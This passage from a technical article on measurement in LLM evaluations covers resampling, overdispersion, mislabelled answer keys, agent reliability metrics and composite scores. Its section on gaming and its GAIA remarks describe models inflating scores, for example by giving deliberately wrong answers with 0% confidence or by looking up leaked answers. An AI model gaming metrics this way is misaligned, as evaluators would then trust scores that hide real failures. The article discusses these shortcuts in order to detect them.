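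Repeats help more when two models answer the same items, because much of the variation in difficulty then cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one run per model and no matching of items, two models that are about 50% accurate must differ by 11 percentage points to be statistically distinguishable. Matching the items and averaging over many runs reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. New items would still reduce the variance at least as much per response, since they shrink both the variation between items and the variation between runs. But someone has to write and check each new item, whereas a repeat only takes computing time.

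Some measures need repeats however many items there are. For example, only more runs lower the noise floor of the mean absolute change. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) works out how to divide a fixed number of calls to a model grader between items and repeats. More items reduce the error from variation between items, and more repeats reduce one part of the noise in the calls, so the best division usually lies between the two extremes.

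Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to save on repeats. In his example with true-or-false questions, this makes a model always right on an item it had a 60% chance of getting right, and always wrong on one where it had a 40% chance. The variance between items rises from 1/12 to 1/4. That is as large as the total variance of a single run at the original temperature, and averaging over repeats can't reduce it. For multiple-choice questions that the model answers without reasoning, using the probability it gives to the correct option as the score removes the randomness of sampling an answer, without any repeats.

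When models do the grading, the number of graders also matters. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulated 7,200 ratings of 120 written requests by language learners, using three graders, four wordings of the grading instructions and five runs. Reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the texts, was 0.74 with one rating per text and only 0.78 with five runs of the same grader and wording. Four ratings per text, from two graders each using two wordings, gave 0.88. Kishore chose the sizes of the simulated effects, so these figures illustrate the method and don't describe real graders.

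A grader may also favour certain models, and only adding graders reduces this bias. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that adding items doesn't average it out, because the grader has the same bias on every item.

A benchmark can repeat some wordings more often than others. With five runs of the original wording and two of each of the other nine, the design above needs 115,000 responses instead of 250,000. Two runs of each wording are enough to separate flips caused by the change in wording from flips that would occur on a rerun of the same wording, although the estimate for any single wording is less precise.

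### Dependent items and pairs

Running a model once on ten wordings of each of 500 items produces 5,000 rows, but the rows are not independent. If the wording never affected the result, the nine extra wordings would add no information about accuracy. An evaluator who treated the rows as independent would then report a confidence interval about a third as wide as it should be.

The same thing happens whenever questions come in groups. Miller measured the effect on three benchmarks, using a standard error that allows for correlation within groups. MGSM's 2,500 mathematics questions are 250 problems translated into several languages. Allowing for this grouping raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points, about what 700 independent questions would give. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and its standard error was three times what the simple formula gave. On RACE-H, another reading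 test, the increase was only 10%, so the correction has to be estimated from each benchmark's data.

Pairs of models are dependent too, because each model appears in many of them. With 38 models there are 703 pairs, and each model is in 37 of them. One unusual model therefore affects 37 results. Tieman and Markou describe this by splitting the variation between pairs into a part from each of the two models, with variance $\sigma_g^2$, and a part peculiar to the pair, with variance $\sigma_e^2$. For $M$ models, the variance of the average over all pairs is

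$$\frac{4\sigma_g^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{M(M-1)/2}$$

The first term shrinks as the number of models grows, regardless of the number of pairs. If the two variances are equal, two-thirds of the variation between pairs comes from single models. That is near the low end of the range Tieman and Markou found for shared wrong answers (61% to 85%, measured in ranks). With equal variances, the average over 703 pairs is about as precise as an average over 28 independent pairs, and the average over the 45 pairs in the ten-model budget is about as precise as one over 7.

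### Resampling by item, by model or by both

The bootstrap can handle this dependence if it resamples whole groups instead of single rows. To resample by item, the computer draws 500 items at random with replacement and keeps every wording, repeat and model for each one. To resample by model, it draws models with replacement, forms all the pairs among them and recalculates the result. Tieman and Markou did this 2,000 times. When a draw included a model twice, they counted its pairs with other models twice and left out its pair with itself. To resample both, the computer draws items and models separately and keeps the rows that belong to both a drawn item and a drawn model.

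The choice depends on what the interval is supposed to describe:

| Resampled | What the interval describes |
|---|---|
| Repeats only | The same models on the same items, run again |
| Items | The same models on other items of this kind |
| Models | Other models of this kind on the same items |
| Items and models | Other models of this kind on other items of this kind |

Someone choosing between two particular models should resample items. To claim that language models in general share errors, a researcher also needs to resample models and argue that the tested ones represent the rest. Ten models from three companies may represent little beyond those companies, and they give only a rough estimate of how much models vary. In Kishore's simulation with three graders, the estimated variance in grader strictness was 0.08, with an interval from 0.02 to 4.1.

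Ding reported two kinds of interval for his analysis of repeated GPT-4.1 answers. The 53 participants had each written their own prompts, and several often had the same question. For the smallest model on AIME, the correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.47, with an interval of 0.38 to 0.54 when Ding resampled questions and 0.25 to 0.64 when he resampled participants and then questions within each participant. On GPQA, the two intervals were much more alike. Both methods supported a positive correlation, but someone using a new prompt on AIME should expect more uncertainty than the narrower interval reflects.

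Resampling methods cannot measure uncertainty when the sample contains no errors. If a model gets all 100 items right, every resample is also perfect and the interval has zero width, even though a model with a true accuracy of 97% would get a perfect score about 5% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual error-bar formula fails in the same way with fewer than a few hundred items, and proposes Bayesian intervals, including a version for grouped questions.

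### Overdispersion

Repeated results can vary more than independent trials with the predicted chance of success would. Statisticians call this overdispersion. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, a paper for a workshop at the 2026 ICML conference, added it to a Rasch model, which predicts success from a model's ability and an item's difficulty. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which builds on their work, writes out a model of this kind:

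$$\text{logit}(p_{ij}) = \alpha + \theta_i - \delta_j \qquad y_{ij} \sim \text{BetaBinomial}\big(n,\ \kappa p_{ij},\ \kappa(1-p_{ij})\big)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the ability of model $i$, $\delta_j$ is the difficulty of item $j$, $\alpha$ sets the overall level, and $y_{ij}$ is the number of successes in $n$ runs. A small $\kappa$ means strong overdispersion. Suppose the predicted chance of success is 50% and there are five runs. If the runs were independent, all five would have the same result about 6% of the time. With $\kappa = 2$, every number of successes from 0 to 5 is equally likely, so all five agree 33% of the time. The five runs then give as much information about the predicted chance as 2.1 independent runs would.

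Buran and Čadek applied their model to AIME 2025 and to Toolathlon, which tests agents on tasks that require software tools. The model fitted both sets of results markedly better when it allowed for overdispersion. The ranking of the agents hardly changed (rank correlation of at least 0.995), but standard methods had substantially underestimated the uncertainty, so a small lead that looked secure under those methods may not be.

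Overdispersion can appear even when runs are independent. A Rasch model gives the same prediction for any two items of equal difficulty, but a language model may know the answer to only one of them, and will then get that one right in every run and the other wrong in every run. In *HoF-Bench*, ten language models searched for each of 95 real software vulnerabilities four times. Allowing for overdispersion improved the statistical model's fit by 155 units of predictive log score, but by only 105 when the statistical model could also vary how sharply each item separated strong language models from weak ones. This is some evidence that part of the apparent overdispersion came from too simple a description of the items.

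Agent runs can also be truly dependent, for example when they all need a website that is down. An evaluator can detect this by comparing the total scores of complete runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), six agent set-ups each attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times. Single-run scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, with standard deviations above 1.5 points even at temperature 0. Independent runs could produce a standard deviation of that size if many tasks had a chance of success well away from 0 and 1, so the variation isn't evidence of dependence. It is still a good reason to run agents more than once.

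Ignoring overdispersion can make intervals far too narrow. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) used repeated verdicts from model graders to estimate how often the graders accepted wrong answers. Intervals that assumed independent verdicts did not contain the rate calculated from human labels in any of the 42 settings. Allowing for correlated verdicts helped considerably, but on the harder of two datasets the intervals still contained that rate in only 57% of settings.

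### When models make few errors

Faulty answer keys can account for most of a good model's apparent errors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 keys are wrong and a model gives the true answer to all 20 items. If it answers 90% of the other 980 correctly, it makes 98 real errors, and the faulty keys make up 17% of its apparent errors. If it answers 99% correctly, it makes about 10 real errors, and the faulty keys make up 67%. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found four benchmarks, including GSM8K, where the share of mislabelled or badly written questions exceeded the error rate reported for leading models.

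Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that people have since relabelled. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong, rising to 28% among the images that one standard classifier got wrong and 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers got wrong. Another 26% of those 1,892 images had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% showed one labelled object that none of the classifiers recognised, which is the kind of image a search for hard cases is meant to find. The percentages may differ for text, but the share of wrong labels rises for the same reason. Good models answer most sound items correctly, but a correct answer to an item with a wrong key is still marked wrong.

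Larger pools of ordinary items preserve the mix of questions but soon become impractical. Collecting 100 shared errors from two independent models would take 40,000 items at 95% accuracy and a million at 99%. The proportion of errors due to faulty answer keys would also stay the same.

Models make more errors on harder items, so fewer items are needed to collect the same number of errors. Two models that err independently would share about 63 errors in 1,000 items at 75% accuracy, compared with 2.5 at 95%. But results on hard items may not apply to ordinary ones, especially for calibration, which often changes with difficulty. Hard tasks also tend to be expensive, so there are few of them. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* notes that many benchmarks for agents have fewer than 1,000 tasks and that Terminal-Bench has fewer than 100. A single success on a famous open problem is informative,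 but once models succeed on some tasks and fail on others, a small benchmark of hard tasks has the same sampling error as any other benchmark of its size.

### Selecting items that models failed

Another option is to run a panel of models on a large pool and keep the items that most of them fail. This reduces the number of responses needed later, but it biases the results against the panel, as Li (2026) explains in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* Suppose four panel models each have a 50% chance of success on every item, and we keep an item only if fewer than two of them succeed. If exactly one of three of the models succeeds, we keep the item only if the fourth fails. Each panel member therefore scores 20% on the remaining items, while an equally good model from outside the panel scores 50%.

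In this example, running the panel again would remove the penalty because the failures were pure chance, but real failures often repeat. On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, Li found that the penalty persisted when panel members answered a differently formatted prompt. When half the panel came from one model family, other models in that family were also at a slight disadvantage, even though they had not been used in the selection. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) had raised the same concern about models that share a base with the model used for filtering, and found that the ranking changed with the choice of filter.

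The effect on published rankings may be limited. Li also examined the MMLU questions that were kept for MMLU-Pro after filtering by a panel of models, in which the Llama 2 line had half the votes. The order of models changed more on these questions than on comparable sets, but mainly among models derived from Llama 2 and models that did little better than guessing. Li could not establish that any panel member had changed places with a model unrelated to the panel.

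Selecting items can distort the measures in the response table more than it distorts a ranking. Keeping the items that most of the panel failed increases the number of errors its members share. It can also make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. If the model is right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, a benchmark that keeps mostly the 10% it got wrong will show high confidence and low accuracy.

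Benchmark builders can reduce these problems by using models they won't test, preferably from other families, to select items, and by having people check the selected items. For ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a classifier had got wrong, annotators picked out the clear images after the filtering. Guo had a sample relabelled and found that about 10% of the labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself.

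They can also keep a random sample of the items that the panel passed. Suppose a panel fails 1,000 items in a pool of 10,000. The benchmark keeps all of those and a random 500 of the other 9,000, each with a weight of 18. If a model is right on 60% of the failed items and 98% of the sampled ones, its estimated accuracy on the whole pool is 94.2%. It makes 410 errors on the 1,500 items, compared with about 87 on an ordinary random sample of the same size. The weights also remove the bias against panel members from averages such as accuracy, but they make the estimates sensitive to a few items, because each error in the random part counts as 18.

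## Checking validity and reporting the measures together

A score can be calculated correctly and still not measure the property it is named after. An agent that fails every task on every run can get a perfect consistency score, and a model that always reports the same confidence can have an ECE of 0. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a score captures the property it is meant to measure.

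### Five tests for a measure

Benchmark builders can check a measure in five steps:

1. Repeat it. Split the items at random into two halves, score every model on each half, and correlate the two sets of scores. If the correlation is $r$, two full-length benchmarks of the same kind should correlate at about $2r/(1+r)$, so a correlation of 0.6 between halves becomes 0.75.
2. Compare it with a different method for the same property.
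3. Check that it adds information beyond accuracy.
4. Plant a known defect and see whether the score changes by the right amount.
5. Use it to predict behaviour on new tasks, and write the prediction down before running them.

Comparing random halves of the items shows only how much results depend on the choice of items. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that rankings of agents also depend on the mix of item difficulties and on the grader. It suggests splitting the variance to find out whether an agent's lead is general or comes from certain tasks.

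The second and fourth tests need a different design for each property:

| Property | Another method | Planted defect | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Let one model review the other's answers and count the errors it misses | On a random 20% of items, overwrite one model's answers with the other's | For equally accurate models, error consistency rises from 0.30 to 0.44 |
| Stability | Compare shifts in answer probabilities with shifts in repeated runs | On 5% of items that the model always gets right, make every answer to the reworded version wrong | Flips beyond the rerun rate rise by 5 points |
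| Calibration | Let the model decline when a wrong answer costs three points and a right one earns one, so that answering pays only above 75% confidence | Lower every confidence value by 10 points | Confidence minus accuracy falls by 10 points, and AUROC stays the same |
| Structured error | Have people sort the errors without seeing the automatic categories | Mark 30% of the right answers on one topic as wrong | The search finds that topic, and finds nothing after someone shuffles the marks |

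Adding these defects takes very little work, because an evaluator can put them in a copy of the response table without running any model. But they test only the calculation. To test the whole procedure, the evaluator has to introduce a fault earlier, in the prompts, the answer key or the model.

τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service, contained such a fault by accident. An earlier team had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, compared agents' scores with and without the faulty tasks. Without them, calibration improved for almost every agent, because confident, correct work had been marked wrong. Consistency between runs didn't reliably improve. Valid measures should behave roughly this way, since a wrong answer key needn't affect whether an agent gets the same result twice. But removing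 the tasks also changed the mix of difficulty, so the comparison isolates the effect of the errors less well than a planted defect would.

### An audit of attitudes to risk

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) applied some of these tests to a benchmark of how willing models are to take risks. In the basic item, a model chooses between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (units in an imaginary game) and a sure amount. The researchers presented each sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens 50 times. From the choices they estimated the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the model values as much as the gamble. The gamble has an expected payoff of 10. A model that maximises expected payoff gets an estimate of about 9.5, because it gambles when offered 9 and takes a sure 10.

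The researchers distinguish test-retest reliability from parallel-forms reliability, which correspond to sampling stability and perturbation stability. For the first, they repeated the identical prompt. For the second, they changed the order of the options, the response format, and whether the eleven amounts appeared together or separately. They also wrote 37 versions with the same information and 31 with an addition that shouldn't matter, such as a remark that a financial adviser will review the answer. The results for four models are in tokens:

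| What varied | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: identical prompt (standard deviation) | 0.312 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.002 |
| Wording, with the same information | 0.860 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| An irrelevant addition | 0.907 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Option order | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Amounts together or separate | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Response format | 0.431 | 0.185 | 0.022 | 0 |

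The last five rows give the largest difference between any two versions, excluding the most extreme fifth of the reworded and added-sentence versions. All the numbers measure spread, so Opus 5 is the least stable of the four. The paper's text wrongly describes it as "substantially more stable" than the others.

The zeros could hide small shifts because the sure amounts go up in steps of one token. A model whose real switching point moved from 9.1 to 9.9 would make exactly the same choices. The researchers also did not subtract a noise floor, which matters little for the three steady models but makes the smaller figures for Opus 5 hard to interpret.

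Mikaelson and colleagues also tested 15 OpenAI models from five generations. As the models became more stable, their certainty equivalents moved towards the expected payoff, from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Older models came closer to the expected payoff when all the amounts appeared together or when they could reason before answering, both of which make the calculation easier. The researchers therefore suspect that newer models are stable because they solve the item as arithmetic, which gives the same result however the question is worded.

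Other scenarios suggest that any clear rule has this effect. When a bad outcome triggered a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, models were cautious, and rewording shifted their choices by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 in three scenarios without a clear rule. A high stability score on this benchmark may therefore reflect a rule the model has found for the item rather than a settled attitude to risk.

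It also doesn't show that the model will apply the same rule elsewhere. With dollars instead of tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral about risk when the gamble's expected payoff was $10, but at $10 million it would accept about 8% less than the expected payoff to avoid gambling. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, this discount rose from about 5% to about 15%.

The closest thing to a predictive test checks whether each model's choices in purely numerical gambles predict its choices in 21 situations. Thirteen of these were realistic, such as choosing a crop variety or investing a pension fund, and eight were token games. The predictions held for Claude Sonnet 5 in every situation that could be compared, and failed for GPT-5.6 Sol only on the pension fund. Opus 5 matched the predictions in all eight token games but was more cautious than predicted in nine of the realistic situations, a difference that a benchmark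 made up only of token games would not have shown.

All of these were still written choices, and Mikaelson and colleagues didn't test whether the profiles predict what models do as agents, such as breaking rules to finish a task. They had to exclude Claude Opus 5.5 because it refused so often. In one scenario about AI autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. That is a larger effect of wording than any in the table above, and a score based only on completed answers would omit it.

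### Whether stability is separate from accuracy

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) conclude that measuring robustness, or stability, separately from accuracy deserves less emphasis. They tested nine open models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. Each question came in 24 versions, which combined two phrasings, two numbers of worked examples, three levels of noise in the prompt and two temperatures. A question counted as robust if the model gave the same answer to all 24 versions. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness.

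Arithmetic alone doesn't explain the relationship between accuracy and robustness. A model with 95% accuracy could have a robustness of 0 if it failed each question in at least one of its 24 versions. On IMDB, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, accuracy was between 95% and 97%. If failures had been independent across versions, 33% to 54% of the questions would have been robust, but 81% to 94% were.

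However, much of the variance comes from differences between datasets. Average accuracy was 45% on GPQA and 97% on IMDB, so the regression largely shows that models are steadier on easy material. Someone choosing a model for one task needs to compare models on the same dataset, where accuracy can be a poor guide to robustness. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, but 78% of the larger model's answers were robust, compared with 56% of the smaller model's. With 100 questions, that gap is more than three standard errors. On MMLU, the same two models differed by 6 points in accuracy and 40 points in robustness.

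Rabanser and colleagues answer the general objection by noting that capability guarantees reliability only at perfect accuracy. Stability does become redundant very close to that limit. For example, a model with 99.9% accuracy over 24 versions can vary on at most 2.4% of the questions.

To check whether stability adds information beyond accuracy on a particular benchmark, evaluators can predict each model's stability from its accuracy on that dataset. If the differences in stability that accuracy doesn't predict reappear on a second set of items, the stability measure adds information. The measure should also separate random variation between reruns of the same prompt from the effect of changing the wording, which Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' count of matching answers doesn't do.

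### Which accuracy a benchmark estimates

Stability also affects what an accuracy score means. Each benchmark item normally has one wording, chosen by its author, but readers take the score to apply to other ordinary wordings too. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should state what they mean by capability before they estimate it. If the target is performance over natural wordings, the original wording is a sample of one. Its error on item $i$ can be estimated from $m$ rewordings:

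$$D_i = \phi_i^{\text{orig}} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\phi_{ij}$$

where $\phi$ is the success rate under each wording. If a model succeeds 90% of the time with the original wording and 75% on average over the rewordings, $D_i$ is 15 points.

Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight tasks, such as finding a rhyme or recognising sarcasm, with 20 rewordings per question. Accuracy with the original wording differed from the average over rewordings by as much as 15 points for a whole task. The original wording overstated accuracy for some models and understated it for others, so no single correction would have fixed the ranking. On a task about causes, the original wording placed a smaller model above a larger one in both the Qwen and Gemma families, and the rewordings reversed both results. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the differences were at most about 8 points on film recommendations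 and somewhat larger on GPQA.

They also report that success on a single question varied by an average of 10 to 50 points between wordings. This figure is less informative because they apparently ran each rewording only once. A model with an even chance of success would then show a variation of 50 points even if the wording had no effect.

Averaging over rewordings doesn't reveal a true score either, because the average depends on who or what wrote them. Jo and Wilson acknowledge that nobody can know the full distribution of natural wordings. If the system is deployed, benchmark developers can get closer to a true score by sampling real requests from its users. Otherwise, they should report the two averages separately and explain how they produced the rewordings.

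The choice of statistical model matters in the same way. One Qwen model had equal accuracy on two tasks, but item response theory gave it a lower ability score on the task with easier questions. Both results are valid because accuracy and ability scores measure different things. Jo and Wilson therefore propose an "Evaluation Card" for reporting what a higher score means, how the tasks are structured, which sources of variation the evaluator averaged over or held fixed, and whether the conclusions hold under other reasonable assumptions.

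### Reliability of agents

Rabanser and colleagues measured several properties together for agents, using twelve metrics in four groups:

| Group | Metrics | Closest property |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same mix of actions, same order of actions, similar cost | Sampling stability |
| Robustness | Share of accuracy kept when tools fail, when data formats change, and when instructions are reworded | Perturbation stability |
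| Predictability | ECE, AUROC and Brier score | Calibration and discrimination |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation, severity of the violations | Partly structured error |

None of the metrics measures agreement between agents. The version published at ICML 2026 includes 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Newer models have since replaced even the latest of these. Each agent made five attempts at each of 165 GAIA tasks, which require web browsing and work with files, and at each of the 26 τ-bench tasks that are sound.

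Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months while overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it worsened for some of the newest models.

Scores on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public leaderboard, suggest that much of the improvement in calibration could have come from accuracy rising towards a level of confidence that hardly changed. If an agent is overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. That gives 17% + 64%, or 81%, for the least accurate agent and 75% + 7%, or 82%, for the agent at the top of the leaderboard. Rising accuracy with little change in confidence would also explain why discrimination didn't improve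 as much. The most accurate agent, at 80%, has an AUROC of 0.54, so its confidence is almost useless for finding its own failures.

The overall reliability score adds little information beyond accuracy. Across the 15 agents on the leaderboard, its correlation with accuracy is 0.92. The score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Predictability is measured by the Brier score, which has a correlation of 0.93 with accuracy. Consistency and robustness have lower correlations with accuracy, 0.54 and 0.31, so each adds more information beyond accuracy than the overall score does.

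That correlation doesn't contradict the finding of slow gains, which is about the size of the improvement. But the size depends on the scale. The least accurate agent already has a reliability of 0.69, mainly because nearly all the agents score above 0.84 for robustness. This leaves little room for improvement, and gains in reliability and accuracy have no common unit for comparison. The findings for single metrics are easier to interpret.

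The metric for repeated outcomes is $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of successful runs on a task. It is 1 if all five runs have the same result and 0.36 if four succeed. An earlier version mistakenly gave 0 to every task with mixed results, which four readers noticed independently. Noise still inflates the corrected metric. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but with five runs it would average 0.20 because the share of successful runs varies by chance. The metric also gives high scores to agents that fail consistently. The least accurate agent scores 0.80, the fifth highest of the 15.

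The Princeton team also found three ways agents could get GAIA's answers. A file in the agent's folder contained them, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and copies were available online. The team closed all three before the final results. An agent that looks up answers can appear accurate and consistent, and neither score would show that it had looked them up.

### One score or several

A single reliability score has obvious attractions. People choosing a model want a ranking, and a long list of metrics lets every developer advertise the one on which its model does best. Salla, Saravanan and Kota (2026), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, propose the Composite Reliability Score for this purpose. It is a weighted average of calibration ($C$), the share of accuracy kept after changes to the input ($R$), and how well uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones ($U$):

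$$\text{CRS} = \alpha C + \beta R + \gamma U$$

The standard version weights the three equally. Two invented models show how much depends on that choice. Model X has scores of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.60 for $C$, $R$ and $U$, and model Y has 0.60, 0.84 and 0.60. The weights below are the three sets that Salla and colleagues tried:

| Weights for C, R and U | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.70 | 0.68 |
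| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

X wins with the first two sets and Y with the third, although neither model has changed.

Salla and colleagues report that the top and bottom of their ranking of ten open models stayed the same under all three sets of weights. But the leading model, Mistral-8x22B, had the highest value on every component, so no weights could have displaced it. Its reliability label does depend on the weights. Scores of 0.8 or more count as "high" reliability, suitable for use with minimal supervision. Mistral-8x22B scores 0.81 with equal weights but 0.79 with the third set, which would make it "moderate".

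The calibration component adds another problem, because it compares each model's ECE with the worst in the group:

$$C = 1 - \frac{\text{ECE}}{\text{ECE}_{\max}}$$

Falcon-7B had the highest ECE, 0.062, so it gets 0 for calibration, although that error is fairly small. Removing Falcon-7B from the comparison would lower the calibration score of every other model.

The published scores also don't follow from the formulas. Mistral-8x22B's ECE of 0.031 should give a calibration score of 0.50, or 0.60 after the best recalibration, but the table lists 0.91. Falcon-7B's three components average 0.31, but its reported total is 0.52. Readers can detect such mistakes only because the paper lists the components.

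A weighted average also lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, which is often unacceptable. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their total because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1% would still have a high average. They suggest that organisations set minimum levels for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial into production. Choosing these levels before the test and publishing a fixed profile in full also prevents developers from picking flattering metrics. A single number makes sense when its weights come from a real decision, such as one that balances the harm from a missed error against the work of checking an answer.

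### How the measures can be gamed

Each measure has a cheap way to a good score, and usually another measure that exposes it:

| Measure | How to get a good score without improving | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| False agreement | Reject every claim, so that no false one gets through | The share of true claims accepted |
| Error agreement | Choose wrong answers at random | Accuracy and joint failure |
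| Stability | Always answer B, or store the first answer and repeat it | Edits that change the correct answer |
| Share of accuracy kept after rewording | Do worse on the original wording | Both accuracy figures |
| ECE | Always report the average accuracy as the confidence | AUROC and the Brier score |
| Brier score | Choose an option that is clearly wrong and report 0% confidence | Accuracy |
| Error rates by topic | Merge a weak topic with a strong one | Topics fixed before the run |

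A model can get the best possible Brier score by deliberately giving wrong answers with 0% confidence, since each has a squared error of 0. This works even though the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, because the model chooses the answer as well as the confidence.

A developer can arrive at the same shortcuts without intending to, by training models on one of these scores or keeping whichever version scores best. Rabanser and colleagues warn that improving the scores without removing the underlying failures could create a false sense of security. Reporting the measures together makes it harder to improve the scores this way, because most of the shortcuts worsen another score.

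### A model report

System H, an invented example, answers four-option questions for a company's support staff. The company plans to have a second model, K, answer the same questions, and to send an answer to a person when the two disagree.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original wording | 88.0% | 86.2–89.8% |
| Accuracy, average of five rewordings | 86.4% | 84.6–88.2% |
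| Agreement: error consistency with K | 0.36 | 0.26–0.46 |
| Agreement: share of H's errors that K repeats | 35% | 26–44% |
| Sampling stability: flips between identical runs | 6.0% | 5.0–7.0% |
| Perturbation stability: extra flips after rewording | 2.8 points | 2.0–3.6 |
| Calibration: average confidence minus accuracy | +5.0 points | 3.2–6.8 |
| Calibration and discrimination: Brier score | 0.096 | 0.083–0.109 |
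| Discrimination: AUROC | 0.75 | 0.70–0.80 |
| Structured error: error rate on questions about time zones | 30% | 17–43% |

The settings belong in the same report:

- Items: 1,000 questions, with 12 answers in the key corrected before marking.
- Runs: five of the original wording and two of each rewording, or 15,000 responses from H, plus five runs of K on the original wording (85.0% accurate).
- Model: exact version and date of access, temperature 1.0, medium reasoning effort.
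- Rewordings: written by a model from another company and checked by two people.
- Confidence: a percentage that H states after its answer. H used only two values, 97% (right 95% of the time) and 81% (right 67% of the time).
- Marking: a program compares the chosen letter with the key. Three refusals count as wrong and are left out of the calibration figures.
- Structured error: half of the items served to find the pattern, and the result comes from the 50 questions about time zones in the other half. The error rate on other topics was 10%.
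- Intervals: from resampling items, so they apply to these two models on similar questions.
- Prediction: before a pilot with 400 new questions, the evaluators predicted that K would repeat 35% of H's errors. It repeated 17 of 46, or 37%.

The company can compare two ways of catching errors. In 1,000 answers, H makes about 120 errors. K gives a different answer on 168 questions, and checking those would find 78 of the errors. Checking the 250 answers with 81% confidence instead would find about 83. If a missed error costs €50 and a check costs €2, using confidence is slightly cheaper, at about €2,380 against €2,440. If a check costs €10, using K is cheaper, at about €3,780 against €4,380. These totals exclude the cost of running K.
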